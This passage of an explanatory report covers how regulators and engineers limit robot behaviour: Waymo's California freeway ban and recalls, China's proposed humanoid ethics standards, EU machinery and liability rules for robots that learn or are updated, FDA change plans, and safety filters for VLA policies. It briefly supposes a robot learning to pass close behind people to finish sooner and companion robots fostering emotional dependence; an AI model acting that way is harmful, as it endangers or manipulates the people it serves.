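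The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage, widely shared on social media, of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

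On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, and on 17 November it made the order public. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (The Straits Times) quotes the DMV's statement, which found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. According to *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026), the DMV also said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective measures. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

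The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also paused its driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept its cars running on city streets and said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Citing the filing, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November Waymo still had no software fix, so its only remedy was to stay off freeways.

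The second recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May a Waymo stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car pulled out and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times, in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, reports that Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

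The DMV could have gone further and suspended the entire driverless fleet. Its rules let it immediately suspend any vehicle under an open federal recall of its driving system, and the closed-lane recall covers every driverless car. It has left the cars on city streets, where the defect does not arise. Waymo also points to a crash record better than that of human drivers, which a later section examines.

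The DMV's order also changed the kind of limit the cars have to obey. A car can tell whether it is on a freeway by comparing its position with a map, but to tell whether a lane is closed, it has to interpret cones, signs and flashing lights. According to Waymo, its software in the May incidents failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A maker's good-faith certification that its cars will not operate in some condition is worth little if the cars can't recognise that condition. A ban on freeways is cruder than a ban on closed lanes and prevents a lot of useful driving, but the cars can obey it without having to recognise construction zones.

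### How a regulator finds out

The ban came five days after the incident on Interstate 280. That is fast for a regulator, but it could act only after someone noticed what the cars were doing.

Makers with a deployment permit report collisions, immobilised cars, certain system failures and miles driven. A car that enters a closed lane, hits nothing and drives out again might appear in none of these reports. The DMV might learn of the incident later, because the maker must send it a copy of any defect report filed with the federal regulator. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can also issue a notice of noncompliance. The maker must send this notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can demand details of any incident, including one it learned about from social media.

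Enforcing these rules works best where there are witnesses. The incident on Interstate 280 happened in front of highway patrol officers, and somebody filmed it. In one of the May incidents, police chased a Waymo carrying a couple through a construction zone, and one of the passengers later described the ride to CBS News. NHTSA began investigating how Waymos behave around stopped school buses after a media report of a single case. The DMV mentioned one closed-lane incident from that autumn in its public statement, while Waymo reported eleven in its recall filing, including three that happened after the video had spread and before the order. It isn't clear how many of these the DMV knew about when it acted.

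Detecting violations still matters after a repair. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses, but most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining happened after the company said the fix was in place.

The freeway ban was also easy to carry out because Waymo owns all the cars and can keep them off freeways from its own offices. A restriction is harder to carry out once a manufacturer has sold its cars to the public, because the DMV's rules require it to tell each owner about the restriction and the reason for it. A regulator trying to narrow the permitted uses of household robots would face the same difficulty, and police would not be in people's homes to notice violations.

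### China's proposed rules for humanoid robots

China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expects to pass 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper. Many will work in factories, but companies also sell them as companions. In June the Chinese maker UBTech unveiled lifelike, silicone-skinned models that can recognise and reproduce more than 20 emotional expressions and states. The premium versions cost around $137,000.

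On 2 December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments on a plan for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, one of which concerns ethics. The press accounts give its main contents:

- A robot must disclose that it is a robot.
- It must not offer excessive emotional companionship or encourage users to become emotionally dependent on it.
- The user must explicitly confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand.
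- The user must be able to turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch.

The standard would also cover privacy and give each robot a permanent identity code. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the other standards cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, record-keeping and the management of the machines.

None of this is law, and the ministry has published only a proposal to draft the standards, though Eastern Eye (2026), a British weekly, refers to "draft standards" that are open for comment until 9 December. ABC Color reports that the proposal allows 18 months for drafting, so the text might not be ready until the middle of 2028, and it may change a good deal before then. The makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are among those taking part, and at least one participating company sells emotional companions, whose use the standards would limit.

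The word "mandatory" matters because most of China's existing work on humanoids produces voluntary standards. Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes the first six, which cover subjects such as motion control and decision-making. They are recommended standards and take effect on 1 April 2027. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry published a draft guideline in August calling for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028.

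In July 2026, China introduced rules that prohibit minors from having virtual romantic relationships through AI companion apps. Eastern Eye reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots. Those companies can withdraw a feature from all users at once because they run their chatbots as online services, but to comply with a similar ban, the maker of a humanoid may have to change thousands of machines that other people own.

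Only the rule on dependence is an outright ban. The rules on disclosure and the off switch require the maker to add something, and the rule on intimate contact allows it if the user gives permission each time. But all of them would apply to every humanoid, wherever it is, and nobody would have to apply for a permit or get each use approved. That suits a product that tens of thousands of households might buy, because no regulator could review an operational design domain for each home.

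### What an inspector could check

An inspector can easily see whether a robot has the required off switch for affection, and a missing switch is a clear breach. It is harder to establish whether the switch works. If a robot's manner comes from a learned model, there may be no separate routine for affection to disable, and the switch may only add an instruction to stop being affectionate. The inspector would have to talk to the robot for a while to find out whether its behaviour had changed, and would learn only how it behaved in that conversation. A switch that only partly works could therefore pass a quick inspection.

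Disclosure is also fairly easy to check once the rule is settled. According to Global Times, a robot would have to identify itself for as long as it is switched on. Eastern Eye describes an announcement each time the robot is switched on, followed by periodic reminders. A label or a light would satisfy the first version, and an inspector could check it at a glance. Checking the second would take a clock and a fixed interval between reminders. Neither version covers what a robot tells a confused person who asks whether it is human. To test that, an inspector would have to ask the robot in many different ways.

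An inspector could test how a robot handles intimate contact by asking it for a hug, withholding confirmation and seeing what it does, but this only covers situations the inspector thinks of. The standard would also have to define "intimate". A care robot that washes a patient, perhaps every morning, touches them more intimately than one that hugs them. It is unclear whether one confirmation would cover every later wash. If the standard required a fresh confirmation each time and the robot recorded it, an inspector could compare the robot's confirmation records with its contact records. The proposed standard on record-keeping might make this possible.

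The ban on encouraging dependence is the hardest to check because an inspector can't look for a particular component or a single forbidden sentence. A robot that tells its owner once that it missed her is probably harmless. If it says so every evening and sounds hurt whenever she goes out, it may be doing what the ministry wants to prevent, but an inspector would need weeks of recordings to see that. The effect also depends on the owner, since the same words could affect a lonely widower and a busy family of five very differently.

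China's science ministry has separate guidelines that discourage developers from designing robots to maximise the time users spend with them. If a maker trains a robot by reinforcement learning with a reward function that counts minutes of conversation, an inspector with access to the function can see this directly. Inspectors could therefore enforce part of a vague ban by reading the reward function, although they wouldn't catch a robot that learned clinginess by imitating recordings of people. A standard that explicitly banned such reward functions would be narrower than the ministry's proposal and much easier to enforce.

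### Bans on arming robots

The best-known ban on a robot function came from robot makers. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised in an open letter not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review their customers' intended uses where possible. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing.

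The pledge is voluntary. The letter set no penalty for breaking it and assigned nobody to check compliance. The pledge applies only to the companies that signed it, which did not include Ghost Robotics, a US maker whose four-legged robot had appeared with a rifle on its back at an army trade show a year earlier.

Governments have also made rules, though these can be short-lived. In late November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill as a last resort. A week later, after protests, it reversed itself and banned such use for the time being. Europe's task and movement clause does not cover weapons or purpose-built police robots.

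China has recently chosen to license exports of certain legged robots, along with specified joints, software and technologies, rather than ban them. The requirement takes effect on 29 December 2026. According to Global Times, the ministry's reason is that these items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Customs officers can check whether a crate contains a listed robot and whether the exporter has a licence, but the licence does not control what a buyer attaches to the robot after it arrives.

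An inspector can look for a weapon on a four-legged robot, because someone has to mount it and connect a trigger. A humanoid with working hands could instead pick up an ordinary pistol and put it down again, leaving no sign of it on the robot for a later inspection to find. For such a robot, a ban on arming becomes a ban on picking up certain objects, much like the hospital's rule about medicines, and nobody can check compliance by looking at the hardware.

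### Which technique suits the hospital robot

A permit suits most of the hospital robot's role, and the hospital could issue one because it controls the building. The permit would limit the robot to the second-floor corridors, set its hours, and allow it to carry only linen and meals. The hospital could require a map that only its facilities manager can change. If the robot entered Ward B, the manager could remove that stretch of corridor from the map within minutes. Waymo's experience suggests that restricting the robot by map would work better than telling it to watch for open doors, because it would only have to determine its location. The hospital could also let a nurse in charge of a resuscitation order the robot away, copying California's rule that a company must order its cars out of an area within two minutes of a message from emergency officials.

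The weak point is again detecting violations. Six patients asleep at three in the morning are unlikely to notice where the robot goes. But the robot records its own position, so a simple program could compare each night's route with the map and report every room it entered. The hospital would then know more about its robot's movements than the DMV seems to have known about Waymo's.

Bans suit the other two limits, on touching patients and handling medicines, but they should not be national laws. A general ban on robots touching patients would also rule out robots that help people out of bed, and a ban on handling medicines would rule out the machines that pack them in hospital pharmacies. The hospital would do better to make both prohibitions conditions of this robot's permit and, where it can, enforce them with something an inspector can see. Meals and linen could travel in a closed bin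 that only the kitchen and the laundry can load. An inspector could check the lock in a minute, and the nurse with the late tablets could not put them in the bin. The lock would not stop the robot's arm from picking up a pill cup from a trolley outside a ward.

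## What happens to the limits when a robot keeps learning or is updated

A permit or a CE mark covers a robot as it was when somebody assessed it. In California, the maker of a driverless car has to apply again before widening the conditions the car may drive in. Europe has no such permit for the hospital robot, so after each change somebody has to work out whether it is still the machine its maker assessed.

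The robot could change in four ways:

- It learns on the job, adjusting its own weights after each delivery.
- Its maker sends an update that replaces the weights overnight.
- The hospital, or a software firm it hires, adds a skill, perhaps by recording fifty demonstrations of the robot putting towels in a cupboard and retraining the policy on them.
- A technician fits new hardware, such as a stronger gripper.

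When a robot changes, only new hardware is visible from the outside. How European machinery law treats a change depends mostly on whether the maker expected it and how it affects safety, as there are no separate rules for each kind of change.

### Substantial modification

Under the 2006 directive, a large enough change to a machine could require a new CE mark. The directive gave little guidance on how large, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, so makers, safety experts and national bodies judged for themselves. The European Union's Machinery Regulation now defines a "substantial modification". A change counts as one only if it meets all five of these conditions:

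1. Someone changes the machine by physical or digital means, so new software can count as much as a new arm.
2. The change comes after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
3. The maker did not foresee or plan it.
4. It affects safety, by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
5. It requires extra protection of one of two kinds: guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

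The fifth condition excludes many changes. Suppose the towel skill makes the robot swing its arm out across the corridor. The change is substantial if the risk requires a second laser scanner and someone has to reprogram the safety controller to read it, but not if a padded bumper with no wiring is enough. The test depends on what the risk requires, so the hospital can't avoid it by putting up a sign where a scanner is needed. However, the hospital is the first to judge what is required, and it has an incentive to decide that a sign is enough.

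Whoever carries out a substantial modification legally becomes the machine's manufacturer. The hospital would have to assess the modified robot, compile the technical documentation and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the robot conforms. It would also need a notified body if the new parts included a learned safety function. All this would be hard for a buyer that has never seen the training data.

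A non-professional user who substantially modifies a machine for personal use does not become its manufacturer. A parent who teaches a household humanoid to use the stove therefore takes on none of a manufacturer's duties, even where the Regulation covers the humanoid.

Importers and distributors face a stricter rule than hospitals. They become manufacturers if they modify a product in such a way that compliance "might be affected", even if the change doesn't require new guards or a changed safety controller. A dealer who installs the towel skill before delivery could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties, while a hospital that installs the same skill after delivery might not.

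New hardware can also need its own CE mark. The Regulation requires one for "interchangeable equipment", meaning a device that an operator attaches to a machine already in service to change its function or give it a new one. The Regulation excludes tools, but it is debatable whether a gripper is a tool.

### The maker's own updates

The third condition, that the maker did not foresee or plan the change, sets no deadline for that foresight or planning. If plans made after the sale counted, every update a maker writes would be planned, and none could be a substantial modification. It makes more sense to require that the maker foresaw the change when it first assessed the machine. The Regulation's duty to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour supports this reading, because that duty also applies before the sale.

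On that reading, the maker can either describe a future update in its original risk assessment and address the hazards then, or leave the update out and reassess the robot if the update turns out to be substantial. The maker would be tempted to write a vague entry such as "future improvements to manipulation", since it might seem to cover almost anything and often no outside body would read it.

The maker has other duties under either reading. It must take account of design changes in the robots it is still producing. If it has reason to believe that robots already sold do not conform, it must correct, withdraw or recall them.

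### Learning on the job

The Regulation has a more direct rule for robots that learn in use. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". The rule appears twice in section 1.2.1, both times for control systems in general, so a maker can't avoid it by arguing that its robot is not "self-evolving".

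The robot may still learn that one lift is slow at lunchtime and start using the other, but it is not allowed to shorten its stopping distance, even if it concludes that its scanner stops it too early. The maker can enforce this fairly easily by storing the distance in a separate controller that the learning software cannot write to.

The rule is much harder to apply to behaviour that exists only in the weights. A robot might learn by trial and error that it finishes sooner if it passes close behind people. Millions of weights would have shifted slightly, and nobody could point to the setting or rule that changed. The Regulation does not define "setting" or "rule". It also forbids a machine's "parameters" to change in an uncontrolled way where that could be hazardous. Engineers call weights parameters too, although the drafters more likely meant speeds and pressures.

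If these rules cover weights, the maker would have to check each round of learning before the robot acted on it. In practice, the robot would collect data while working, the maker would train and test a new policy elsewhere, and the robot would receive it as an update. There would then be little distinction between learning on the job and being updated.

### What the robot has to record

The Regulation requires several kinds of record:

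- For five years after each upload, the control system must keep a log of the versions of safety software installed since the sale, along with data about interventions.
- Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and keep it for one year.
- Every machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. The Regulation sets no period for keeping this evidence.

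These duties suit safety components better than learned policies. If the hospital robot relies on a conventional scanner to avoid people, its delivery policy is probably not "safety software", so the five-year log could omit the update that taught it a new skill. The general duty to record software changes would cover the update, but the record would show only that a file had changed, not what the robot could now do.

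Access to the records is also limited. The five-year and one-year records are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A hospital that wants to know why its robot turned into Ward B would do better to write access to the logs into its purchase contract.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval in advance for some future changes to a medical device. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The manufacturer lists the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

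The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, which the 2025 reissue keeps. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device is expected to perform afterwards. It must also state how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether updates will be the same for every device or differ by site. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data and retrain, test and release the model, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

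The FDA recommends that a maker's plan for updating a device contain a small number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA will consider plans that include automatic updates, and suggests that makers set boundaries for them. A maker will generally need a new application to change the plan. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but the prohibition on adulterated and misbranded devices comes from statute.

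At least one robot has such a plan. In June 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a new version of Maestro, a two-armed machine from the French company Moon Surgical that holds the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. Its ScoPilot feature recognises surgical tools in the video image and, on the surgeon's command, moves the camera to follow one. The plan allows Moon Surgical to retrain the recognition model on new data so that it detects familiar types of instrument more accurately and across more brands. The company may also add one new type, the cautery hook.

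Each new version has to pass the same kind of tests as the existing one. Moon Surgical tested the existing model on separate videos that included brands that were not in its training data. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to meet the specification, so a good average from a handful of videos would not have been enough. Surgeons will get a release note and a new manual, and a Moon Surgical employee will install the software in person.

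The clearance permits these changes but does not show that the company has since made any of them. Not all surgical robots have such plans. The FDA (2025) database entry for Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci SP, cleared in December 2025, lists no authorised plan.

Moon Surgical's plan is also modest. It improves what the robot can recognise but doesn't change its job of holding and positioning instruments. A delivery robot is probably not a medical device, so its maker could not apply for one of these plans. But the approach would fill a gap in the European rules. Both systems reward a maker for foreseeing a change, but the FDA requires the maker to write down the change and the criteria it must meet, so that an outsider can read them.

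### Who pays when a changed robot hurts someone

The rules described so far apply before anyone gets hurt. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, governs compensation afterwards. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

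The Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, includes 9 December itself. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The Machinery Regulation starts six weeks later, so a robot sold between the two dates would fall under the new liability rules but the old machinery directive. The hospital robot, sold after 20 January, falls under both new laws.

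Member states must also write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and not all of them look ready. Matheson found no published draft in Ireland on 4 December, although the Irish government said it would meet the deadline. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany is well advanced and Spain is at an early stage.

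Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after deployment. The court should therefore judge a robot partly by how learning could change it, as well as by how it behaved on delivery, though this doesn't make every learning robot defective.

The Directive also restricts a defence that would have helped makers of learning robots, namely that the defect arose after the product left their hands. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), makers can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Matheson adds that a product should count as within the maker's control for as long as the maker can still supply updates.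 A robot that downloads new weights every month could therefore remain within the maker's control for its whole working life.

The maker's liability is less clear if the hospital retrained the policy on its own demonstrations. The maker could argue that the defect arose outside its control, and the injured patient could reply that the maker supplied the teaching tool and could have sent a correction. A firm that substantially modifies robots outside the maker's control and resells them is itself liable as a manufacturer.

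Only natural persons can claim, so an injured patient could sue but the hospital could not use the Directive to recover the cost of spoiled medicines. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it does not. A patient has three years to claim after learning of the harm, but the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for only one, so a cautious maker will keep its records for longer.

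### China's identity code for humanoids

Before awarding compensation, a court has to know which robot did the damage and who was responsible for it. In May 2026 China introduced a 29-character identity code for humanoids. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the code has two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and seventeen for the individual robot. By then, more than 100 companies had joined and over 28,000 robots had codes.

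Xinhua describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", but Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) notes that the code so far rests only on a group standard and that mandatory national standards are still being prepared. The ministry's December proposal for humanoids is part of that work.

The code is meant to help establish who is to blame. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc thiết lập “căn cước số” cho robot hình người* lists algorithm upgrades among the situations in which responsibility has been unclear. 周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, quotes the head of the standards committee, Xie Shaofeng, as saying that without reliable data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a faulty product. The standard therefore requires anyone who replaces a key part to get authorisation, link the code to the robot again and retest it.

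That procedure suits a new arm better than a new policy. The code never changes during the robot's life, so it identifies the same body before and after an update. Guangming Daily reports that the model section of the code indicates the robot's level of capability, but an update could make that out of date. The code would help trace a change in behaviour only if its database also recorded each version of the software. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the platform logs a robot's AI training history, along with joint wear and battery status. A training history could show an investigator when the robot learned something new, but not necessarily what it learned.

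### The medicine drawer

Suppose the maker of the hospital robot sends an update that lets it open drawers, so that it can put linen away instead of leaving it at the ward door. The maker trained the new policy on linen cupboards. The drawer of the medicine trolley has the same kind of handle, and the robot can open that drawer too if a nurse leaves it unlocked.

The update is digital and comes after the sale, so it meets the first two conditions for a substantial modification. Whether it meets the third depends on the maker's original risk assessment. If the maker listed linen drawers in that assessment as a planned feature, the update is probably not a substantial modification. In that case, the maker should also have considered medicine drawers, because any hospital has them.

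If the maker foresaw nothing, the update very likely creates a new hazard, since a confused patient could take tablets from a drawer that the robot left open. Whether the update is substantial then depends on the remedy. Adding a sensor that is wired into the safety controller and cuts power to the arm near the trolley would make it substantial. A self-locking trolley would not, because only protection added to the machine counts under the Regulation, and the lock is on the trolley. The self-locking trolley is probably the better remedy, but it would leave the robot with a new ability that nobody had to assess. If the maker instead adds software that blocks the arm's movements towards the trolley, it is unclear whether that software counts as a "protective device".

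The robot's role still excludes medicines. An FDA-style plan would have exposed the problem earlier. "Open drawers" is too broad to test, so the maker would have had to write something like "open these three models of linen cupboard" and set a pass mark. A reviewer could have asked about the trolley.

### An ability nobody uses

Even if the hospital doesn't want the new feature and never asks the robot to open anything, the update is still a modification, because the weights have changed and the definition doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the result. The robot's ability to open drawers is a hazard from the first night. For changes outside a plan, the FDA similarly considers whether a change *could* significantly affect safety.

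A learned policy has no separate routine for opening drawers, so the maker can't ship the robot with that routine switched off. The maker could tell the model not to open drawers, or block the movement from outside, but the ability would still be in the weights. The claim that nobody uses the ability could also become false if one night nurse told the robot to "put this in the drawer."

The case is more awkward if there was no update. Suppose the robot could open drawers from the day it arrived, because its underlying model had learned to do so from another robot in a kitchen, but nobody knew until a nurse happened to ask. The ability is new to the hospital, but nobody has modified the robot, so the rules on substantial modification do not apply. Any fault lies in the maker's original risk assessment.

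A rule about changes therefore works only if someone knows what the robot could do before the change. The hospital could require notice of every update, refuse automatic installation, and have the robot retested on the medicine trolley before it returns to the ward. The hospital should also run the same test on the day the robot arrives, so that it can compare the results.

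## Limits on motion: trained penalties and safety filters

Nobody can delete the ability to open drawers from the hospital robot's weights, but its maker can limit how the arm moves. The maker can train the policy further so that the arm rarely reaches for the medicine trolley, or add separate software between the policy and the motors to block that reach. Researchers have tried both approaches on VLA models since 2025, mostly to prevent collisions.

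### Training with a budget for harm

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot hits something. The designer has to guess how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the policy learns to move fast even when that causes collisions, and if it is too large, the policy may learn to stand still.

Constrained training replaces that guess with a budget. The designer writes a cost function c, which might equal 1 at each step where the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

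maximise E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action, r is the reward, and E means the average over many runs. The budget b is the highest average cost per run that the designer will accept. Most versions give later steps slightly less weight.

The usual method turns this into ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training raises λ when the average cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below, so the designer no longer has to guess the penalty.

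The budget limits only the average number of collisions per run. Suppose the hospital robot makes 200 runs a day and its maker sets b at 0.01. A policy that meets this budget exactly still collides about twice a day. The collisions need not be spread evenly. A policy that never hits anything by day but collides on one in ten of its 20 night runs has the same average. Even a budget of zero would not rule out collisions, because training estimates the average from a limited number of simulated runs and can miss rare collisions.

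Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA model this way. They drew on 150,000 simulated indoor scenes, in which a robot with an arm had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The cost function covered five kinds of trouble:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in tight corners;
- hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see;
- damaging fragile things near the target;
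- dislodging something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

Total safety violations fell by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone, and success rose slightly. On the hardest task, finding an object and picking it up, average violations fell from 43.4 to 8.1 per run, while success rose from 60.5% to 63.7%. That is a large improvement, but a robot that commits about eight violations per run is not fit for a hospital. On the easiest task, picking up an object already in front of the robot, the average was 0.37 violations per run.

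Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, attribute part of the remaining problem to the penalty weight λ, which can oscillate during training and applies even where the robot is in no danger. Their method trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. The policy trains only for reward where it can, and only for getting back to safety where it can't. On a simulated fetching task from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, this cut the average cost from 8.98 to 5.50 and raised the share of runs that completed the task without violations from 34% to 49%. Across five simulated benchmarks, the cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

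A robot that learns from penalties also has to cause some harm during training to find out which actions are penalized, so these studies use simulators. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a learned model of the world for the same reason.

### Rules that are hard to write as costs

A collision is easy to express as a penalty because a simulator can detect it at a single moment. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2021) argues that legal rules are often harder to encode. Some legal rules, such as speed limits and bans on flying drones near airports, are as simple as physical limits because a computer needs only the current speed or position to apply them.

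Other laws, such as those against careless driving, concern a sequence of actions, so a policy that receives only the current situation can't detect that it is halfway through breaking one. Some laws depend on causation. The UK's financial regulator forbids trading algorithms to create or contribute to disorderly markets, but markets can also become disorderly for other reasons. Identifying an attempted crime requires predicting harm that may never happen. Market spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, and Ashton notes that researchers have barely begun to define intent mathematically.

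The hospital robot's rules are simpler than most criminal law, but they raise some of the same problems. A cost function that enforces "Stay out of patient rooms" by checking the robot's position will penalise the policy even if a confused patient pushes the robot through a door. "Do not handle medicines" is harder to apply. If a nurse puts tablets on the tray while the robot is parked, somebody has to decide whether the robot breaks the rule at that moment, when it drives off, or not at all.

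SafeVLA has since narrowed part of the gap Ashton identified, because three of the five kinds of trouble in its cost function (fragile objects, precarious objects and obstacles seen earlier) depend on a sequence of events. But the method assigns the entire cost to the last step of the sequence, and Zhang and colleagues leave dividing it among the steps that led there to future work. Ashton, a computer scientist, cautions that the list of legal problems did not come from a lawyer.

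### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes and, if the action would break a limit, replaces it with the closest action that would not. It does not change the policy's weights. *VLSA* (2025), whose filter became the baseline for much of the 2026 work, contrasts reinforcement learning, which usually treats safety as a soft objective, with a filter, which enforces an explicit constraint as the robot moves.

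To build one, an engineer needs a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. It isn't enough to block actions at the limit itself, because a robot that arrives there at full speed can't stop. The filter therefore restricts how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how cautious the filter is, and smaller values force the robot to slow down earlier. The larger h is, the faster it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. Even if the robot always lets h fall as fast as allowed, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. If some available action always satisfies the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

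When the policy proposes an action a, the filter picks the action ã that satisfies the condition and minimises ‖ã − a‖². If a already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. This is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured about 2 milliseconds per correction on a laptop, compared with 177 milliseconds for each call to the policy.

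Suppose the hospital wants to keep its robot out of Ward B, and let h be the distance d from the robot to the ward's doorway. If the robot approaches at speed v, then d falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 1 metre away, but only 0.2 m/s from 10 centimetres away.

Suppose the robot is half a metre from the doorway, and the policy proposes moving at 1.5 m/s towards it and 0.5 m/s along the corridor. The filter cuts the first speed to 1 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. The robot can calculate its distance from the doorway using a map and its own position.

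### When the brakes are too weak

That calculation assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot moving at 2 m/s satisfies the condition 1 metre from the doorway, but it must brake at 4 m/s² to keep satisfying it. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop, where a is now the braking rate. It therefore crosses the threshold at about 1.4 m/s and stops a metre inside the ward.

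The maker can fix this by matching α to the brakes. A robot with top speed v_max can obey the rule if α is no larger than a/v_max. If the robot can brake at 1 m/s² and has a top speed of 2 m/s, α can be at most 0.5, so the robot must start slowing down 4 metres from the doorway. The maker can also keep α at 2 and cap the speed at 0.5 m/s, so the robot slows only over the last 25 centimetres. Either way, the robot must be able to brake at 1 m/s² with a full load of wet linen on a freshly mopped floor.

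Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) filter the speeds of a robot arm's joints in *VLPSA*. They note that the safety guarantee holds for the physical arm only if its motors follow the filtered speeds closely enough.

Agarwal lists more conditions for the guarantee: an obstacle that stays still, exact knowledge of its shape and the robot's state, a safe starting point, continuous control, and an allowed action at every moment. The working system instead estimates the obstacle's shape from camera images and issues commands every 50 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 10 centimetres. Agarwal therefore treats the fall in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guaranteed one. A later section covers what it takes to prove a filter correct.

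### Finding the point of no return

Reachability analysis takes the braking distance into account from the start. It gives each state s a value:

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over time of ℓ(s_t)

Here ℓ is a safety margin, such as the distance to the doorway, and s_t is the state after t steps. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is zero or more, the robot can stay within the limit indefinitely, but if V is negative, it will eventually break the limit whatever it does.

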